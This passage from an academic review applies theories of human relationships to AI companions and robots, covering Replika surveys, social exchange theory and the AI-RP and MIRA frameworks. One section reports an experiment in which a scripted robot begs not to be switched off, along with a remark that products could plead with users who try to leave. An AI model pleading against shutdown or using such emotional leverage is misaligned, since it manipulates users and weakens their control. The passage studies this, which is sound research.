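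The researchers gave language models several memory systems that store information from past conversations. With a Qwen model, MemOS scored 0.75 on an existing test of keeping up with changing facts about a user, but only 0.11 on the new test of telling accepted proposals from ignored ones. Another system, LangMem, scored 0.75 on tracking changing preferences and 0.23 on the new test. Giving the model the full conversation history instead did not help much (0.14). These were small, fast models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

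Such agents can therefore fill part of the individual, dynamic cell. They can often update what they know about a user, but they are poor at tracking what the user has agreed to. In Clark's theory, both partners know about a proposal once one of them has made it, but it becomes an agreement only if the other accepts. Chen and colleagues tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which often failed to preserve this distinction when they wrote to memory. They recorded 86 to 100% of the ignored proposals they stored as confirmed information or facts about the user.

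The models did much better when they did not have to work out the status of a proposal. A DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on scored 0.07 when the researchers gave it only the proposals, and 0.73 when they also told it which ones the user had accepted. Chen and colleagues then built an add-on that records who proposed something, whether the other side accepted it and when it applies, and that checks this record before the agent does anything consequential. With LangMem, the add-on raised the Qwen model's score from 0.21 to 0.51, so the agent still got about half of the pairs wrong. The add-on takes its central distinction from a theory of human conversation but implements it as a list of agreements, which is not how people are thought to do it.

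## Applying theories of relationships and roles, and the research agenda

An agent that remembers what its user agreed to can hold a better conversation, but the user still needs a reason to come back. Theories of relationships deal with why people seek each other out, stay together and part. In 2011, Krämer and her co-authors reviewed several of these theories and concluded that people would choose and judge an artificial companion by much the same criteria as a human one.

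### Belonging and being liked

In 1995 the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that people have a need to belong, a strong drive to form and keep lasting attachments. Users already have this need, and designers have to choose features that let it extend to a machine. Krämer and her co-authors did not conclude that a robot should have such a need itself. They expected people whose need is already satisfied to be less drawn to a machine.

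There is some evidence for this, though it is thin. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who spent more than three hours a week with either ChatGPT or Replika, a chatbot marketed as a companion. Replika users reported more depression than ChatGPT users. They also reported more loneliness, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .052). Replika users were also older and had lower incomes, and a single survey cannot show whether loneliness led them to the chatbot. In follow-up interviews, however, some users said that it had. One man had tried Replika because he was lonely after separating from his wife, and had been in what he called a virtual relationship for two years.

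People tend to like those they see often, those who resemble them and those who are physically attractive, and Krämer's team expected the same to hold for robots. Reciprocal liking, the tendency to like people who seem to like us, offers designers the clearest advice. It can make up for a lack of similarity, and it can reinforce itself. The psychologists Curtis and Miller found in 1986 that people who believed their partner liked them behaved more likeably and ended up better liked. A robot should therefore seem to enjoy its user's company and might praise the user now and then. But people with a poor opinion of themselves tend not to return friendliness, so Krämer and her co-authors warned against relying on even this rule.

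Two recent experiments support the general advice. In *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, Dolan (2026) describes how Alessia Telari and colleagues had 163 people in Italy chat with a language model for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers instructed the model to be warm and empathetic, instructed it to be factual and unemotional, or left it on its default setting. People felt closer to the warm version and had a greater sense of belonging afterwards. The default and factual versions scored about the same, so the warmth seems to have increased these feelings, rather than the factual tone reducing them.

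In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or deeply personal ones. Its tone mattered more than the topic. Personal questions helped only indirectly, by getting people to reveal more, which gave the chatbot more chances to make them feel understood. Both experiments used a single short chat, and the warm version was more human-like in general, so they cannot show that seeming to be liked made the difference.

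Liking from a machine also differs from liking between people because people can withhold it. Manoli and colleagues interviewed Replika users, including a woman whose disability makes it hard for her to leave home. She valued the chatbot because it would probably never reject her or walk away. Others may find that guaranteed praise means less, and a theory based on human partners gives little guidance on which reaction will prevail over the years.

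### What users get and what they give

In social exchange theory, each partner in a relationship receives rewards, such as help or comfort, and bears costs, such as time and annoyance. People are satisfied if the rewards minus the costs are better than what they expect from past relationships, a standard John Thibaut and Harold Kelley called the comparison level. In Caryl Rusbult's investment model, people's commitment to staying rises with their satisfaction and with whatever they have invested and would lose by leaving, and falls if they have good alternatives.

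Suppose a talking robot gives its owner 6 points of help and causes 4 points of trouble. She has put 3 points of effort into teaching it her routine, and her alternative, a phone app, is worth 2 points. These numbers are invented, as is the assumption that they all count equally. The table shows what happens if she compares the robot with a gadget, from which she expects little, or with a friend.

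| | Compared with a gadget | Compared with a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome (rewards − costs) | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Expected outcome | 1 | 5 |
| Satisfaction (outcome − expectation) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Commitment (satisfaction + investment − alternative) | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 | −3 + 3 − 2 = −2 |

The robot behaves the same in both columns, but the owner keeps it in the first and gives it up in the second. If she had invested 6 points instead of 3, her commitment in the second column would be 1, and she would keep the robot even though it disappointed her.

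The prediction therefore depends on what users compare the machine with, which Krämer and her co-authors left open. They suggested that comparing a robot with a child would raise different expectations from comparing it with a pet. They also noted that people spend a great deal on animals that cannot speak, presumably because the emotional rewards outweigh the costs.

The interviews by Manoli and colleagues suggest that users compare chatbots with both software and people. One user described ChatGPT as an advanced version of Google, while another said no human would put up with someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A man who had stopped looking for human dates once he met his Replika said that human partners always had drawbacks, such as medical issues or a pet he was allergic to. Another, who considered himself married to his Replika, took it to the park on his phone but missed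 holding hands. A single comparison level is therefore too simple, because a chatbot can be more patient than a human but still fail to provide touch.

Equity theory adds fairness to the account, holding that people are happiest when both partners contribute about equally and uneasy when they don't. Krämer's team concluded that a robot has to be useful from the start, so that users feel a balance between what they put in and what they get out. This is sensible advice, but it follows from social exchange theory rather than equity theory. Equity also depends on what the partner puts in, and the robot gives up nothing when it provides a weather forecast.

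In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) compared chatbots with the findings of more than fifty years of research on close relationships. They found that people and chatbots can influence each other, talk often about many things, and create a feeling of support. But chatbots make only superficial requests, so their users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. In *Chatbots and human-human relationships*, Keeler and Murphy (2026) raise as a research question whether people will socialise less with each other if they can have the benefits of a relationship without the effort of maintaining it.

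Some users nevertheless believe they give something back. Twelve of the 30 people Manoli and colleagues interviewed thought their conversations helped the chatbot learn and develop. The woman who valued Replika's loyalty asked herself what she owed it as a partner and regularly backed up their chats, because she had a body and could do things in the world that it could not. Equity theory may describe how such users see the relationship, even though the relationship is no burden to the machine.

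Her backups also resemble what Margaret Clark and Judson Mills call a communal relationship. In an exchange relationship, typical of new acquaintances, people keep track of favours and expect repayment. In a communal relationship, typical of family and close friends, they respond to each other's needs without keeping count. Krämer and her co-authors thought that a relationship with a robot might begin as exchange and become communal. At first the robot would have to give enough practical help to justify keeping it, but later the user might stop keeping count and no longer consider replacing it. For this to happen, the robot would need a model of the user and a memory of their shared history.

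The theory describes the user's side of this change better than the robot's. A user may stop calculating whether the reminders are worth the trouble, but a communal relationship also involves caring for the partner's needs, and the robot has only the needs that the user imagines or the designer makes it express.

### Switching off a robot that objects

Krämer and her co-authors expected relationships with robots to end differently from human ones. They thought people would probably not feel that they were letting a robot down when they ignored it, left the house or ended the relationship. They wrote that if later research showed people did feel sorry, this would raise ethical questions.

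Krämer later worked on a related experiment, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018). Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The participants planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers told them they were testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's replies from a script.

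For half the participants, the robot was sociable. It joked that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself and said it was looking forward to its birthday. For the other half, it was purely functional and only confirmed that it had recorded each answer. At the end, a voice over the loudspeakers told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of each group, the robot then begged not to be switched off and said it was scared.

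Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it (p < .001). Whether the robot had been sociable or functional made no significant difference to this decision. Eight of the 14 people who left it on said they did so because they felt sorry for it, and six because they did not want to act against its will. Others gave reasons unrelated to the robot's feelings, such as curiosity about what it would do next or fear of making a mistake.

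The original doubt therefore holds for a robot that stays silent, since almost everyone switched it off even after a friendly chat. It holds less well for a robot that objects, although 30 of 43 people switched that one off too. A single plea changed people's behaviour, and that effect is closer to the automatic response to social cues that Nass and Moon described than to anything in the theories of relationships. Ten minutes is also too short to build much of a relationship.

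Liking the robot did seem to affect how people felt. Those who met the sociable version liked it more, and people who liked it more reported more stress after the decision. The effect was small. Because the researchers did not vary liking separately, they cannot be sure it caused the stress.

The researchers also measured how long people hesitated before trying to switch the robot off. The average was 10.0 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. People hesitated longest when a functional robot objected, 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds when a sociable one did. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the reverse. They suggest that people needed time to make sense of an emotional outburst from a robot that had shown no feelings. A few very slow participants may account for much of the difference, because the standard deviation in the group whose functional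 robot objected was 15.4 seconds, larger than the average. The comparison also leaves out everyone who never tried to switch the robot off.

Evidence from long-term users counts even more strongly against the original doubt. A ChatGPT user told Manoli and colleagues that he did not think the chatbot was alive, but that deleting the app would feel like "killing it". When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored it. Some of those who complained may have just preferred how the model worked, and Manoli and colleagues interviewed only heavy users, so neither case shows how common such feelings are. But the ethical questions that Krämer's team postponed have become practical. For example, a company could have its product plead with users who try to leave.

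### Who decides what role the machine plays

Krämer and her co-authors had little research to draw on at the macro level. One of the few studies was Kerstin Dautenhahn's survey of 28 people. Many liked the idea of a robot companion at home as an assistant, machine or servant, but only a few wanted one as a friend. They also preferred it to do housework rather than look after children or animals.

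The SERA team relied mainly on its own discussions of both what a companion could be and what it should be. It rejected partner and child as models because it thought a robot's task should not come too close to intimate human relationships. It then considered more distant roles, including a butler, a maid, a health adviser and a manager for one part of the user's life. With any of these roles, users would know what to expect and designers would know what to build.

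In the end, the team decided against giving the robot a single role. People often have more than one role themselves. A friend may also be a colleague, and a mother may be a playmate. Users also decide for themselves how to see the machine and talk to it, whatever the designer intends. The team therefore recommended a companion that is useful, acts on its own initiative, and lets users assign it roles and a personality.

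Manoli and colleagues asked survey participants to rank 16 roles, with 1 as the most important. ChatGPT users ranked assistant (average rank 2.8) and tool (3.0) highest, and partner near the bottom (14.3). Replika users ranked friend first (4.0), followed by adviser (6.4), with partner and assistant tied at 7.0. In the interviews, about half the Replika users also used it for practical tasks such as help with writing, and about a third of the ChatGPT users confided in it or turned to it for emotional support. One woman had two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and the mentor advised her on her relationship with the friend.

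These results support the view that no single role is enough. They give less support to the idea that users choose the role, since most people used each product roughly as its maker advertised it. The advertising may have shaped how they saw the product, or they may have picked the product that offered the role they wanted.

The SERA team's two recommendations also conflict. If users are free to assign the role, some will choose an intimate one, which the team wanted to avoid. Replika, for example, lets users choose a romantic partner as the relationship type, and one man considered himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it. A designer who agrees with the team about intimate roles would have to restrict what users can do, and theories of human roles cannot settle whether that is right.

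### From theory to dialogue

A theory that describes users well may not tell a designer what the robot should say next. Krämer and her co-authors found that developers who wanted to derive dialogue from theory ended up relying on their own experience. Theories of communication are too general to yield particular sentences, and listeners interpret each sentence according to their own background and mood. The team therefore proposed using theory later, to critique a dialogue once someone has written it. Researchers should then test the dialogue on users, and the robot should be able to detect when a remark has gone wrong, repair the damage and learn what to avoid with that person.

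The switch-off experiment shows why testing is necessary. Horstmann and colleagues knew the theories well and still wrongly predicted which combination of conditions would produce the longest hesitation. The effect of the robot's objection also varied between users. It delayed people who had few negative attitudes towards robots, but made no clear difference to those who had many. Horstmann and colleagues report a similar pattern for enthusiasm about technology, though the result was not statistically significant (p = .077).

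Differences like these had been among the most consistent results of the rabbit study. Krämer's team concluded that no design would please everyone, but did not see this as a reason to give up, since engineers manage to build cars even though drivers differ too.

Their research agenda follows from these problems. Researchers should study how long-term relationships develop and change in actual conversations, which connects the relationship level to the micro level. They should use qualitative methods, such as close study of recordings, to understand individual reactions, and quantitative methods to include other factors, such as the task. Because a theory of the machine alone would be of little use, researchers should work towards a "Theory of Companion-Human Interaction" that includes the user from the start of design.

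Part of this agenda dates from around 2001, when Krämer and the psychologist Gary Bente sorted the variables that studies of embodied conversational agents, talking figures with a visible body, should consider. Researchers could vary an agent's behaviour and appearance, and measure whether people accepted it, how efficiently they worked with it and how it affected their behaviour. They also had to consider the task and differences between users. In *Interactions with Artificial Entities Reloaded*, Krämer and Bente (2021) returned to this scheme to review the field's findings over the following twenty years and suggest further research. The scheme suits experiments such as the one with the nodding figure, in which researchers change a feature and measure the response. It does not include time as a variable, so it does not cover how responses change once user and machine have a history together,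 which is part of the 2011 agenda.

### Two frameworks for relationships with AI

Researchers have since proposed frameworks for relationships with AI. In *AI-RP*, Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann (2026) describe how these relationships form in four steps. A chatbot's characteristics shape how users perceive it, their perception guides how they communicate with it, and this communication produces attachment or companionship.

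Much of the framework comes from theories about people. It uses the need to belong to explain what a relationship with a chatbot can offer, and theories of self-disclosure to describe how people open up. It uses social exchange theory, citing the 2011 article, to explain why users stay. The rewards include emotional support, and the costs include technical breakdowns and privacy risks. Because all of these rewards and costs are the user's, the framework keeps social exchange but leaves out equity.

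One of its additions is a profile of six features for comparing chatbots with people, robots and game characters:

- whether the partner is biological or technological
- whether it is physically present or appears through a medium
- whether a human or a computer controls it
- how many social cues it gives
- whether communication goes both ways
- how evenly the two sides take part

On the last point, Rupprechter and colleagues rate chatbots very highly because a chatbot always answers, while a colleague may not. The exchange is balanced only in messages, and they acknowledge that a chatbot has no feelings to share and that the user's sense of mutual care is an illusion, though they do not think this makes the attachment meaningless.

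The framework also combines two explanations that earlier experiments had treated as competing. Users respond automatically to human-like cues while knowing that they are dealing with a machine, and their perception can shift between the two, as with an optical illusion.

Its most useful addition is probably how it measures communication. Researchers would use chat histories and usage logs to record the range of topics, how personal the conversations are, how often and how long people talk, and whether they address the chatbot as a tool or a social partner. Questionnaires often measure the relationship along with the conversation. One existing scale for social interaction with AI includes the statement "My Replika is like a friend". If researchers use such a scale to predict attachment, they are partly predicting attachment from itself. Rupprechter and colleagues report that this can produce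 standardised effects above .70, while indicators of actual behaviour give about .20. The lower figure is more believable, but logs can miss how much a trivial chat about the day means to the user.

The order of the steps is less certain. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI even before the deep talk began, so this belief can affect closeness without a long exchange. Rupprechter and her co-authors allow for other paths, such as attachment affecting perception and communication, and call for studies to test the sequence.

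*Artificial Intelligence and the Psychology of Human Connection* introduces a broader model, the machine-integrated relational adaptation model (MIRA), which consists of antecedents, processes, moderators and outcomes. It too draws on social exchange theory, along with attachment theory and work on epistemic trust, the willingness to rely on what someone else tells us. Three of its four principles concern how AI comes to matter to a user through trust, a sense of closeness, and language that adapts to the user's own.

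The fourth principle concerns whether AI replaces human relationships or improves them. MIRA also distinguishes between AI as a partner and AI as a mediator that shapes how people communicate with each other, for example by helping someone write a message to a friend. The 2011 theory and AI-RP both focus on one user and one machine. MIRA includes the other people in the user's life, who are the ones affected if Keeler and Murphy's concern proves correct. This breadth makes MIRA harder to test as a whole than AI-RP, which specifies what to count in a chat log. A study of whether companions replace friends would need both MIRA and AI-RP, using logs of what users say to the machine and a measure of how much they still see and talk to other people.
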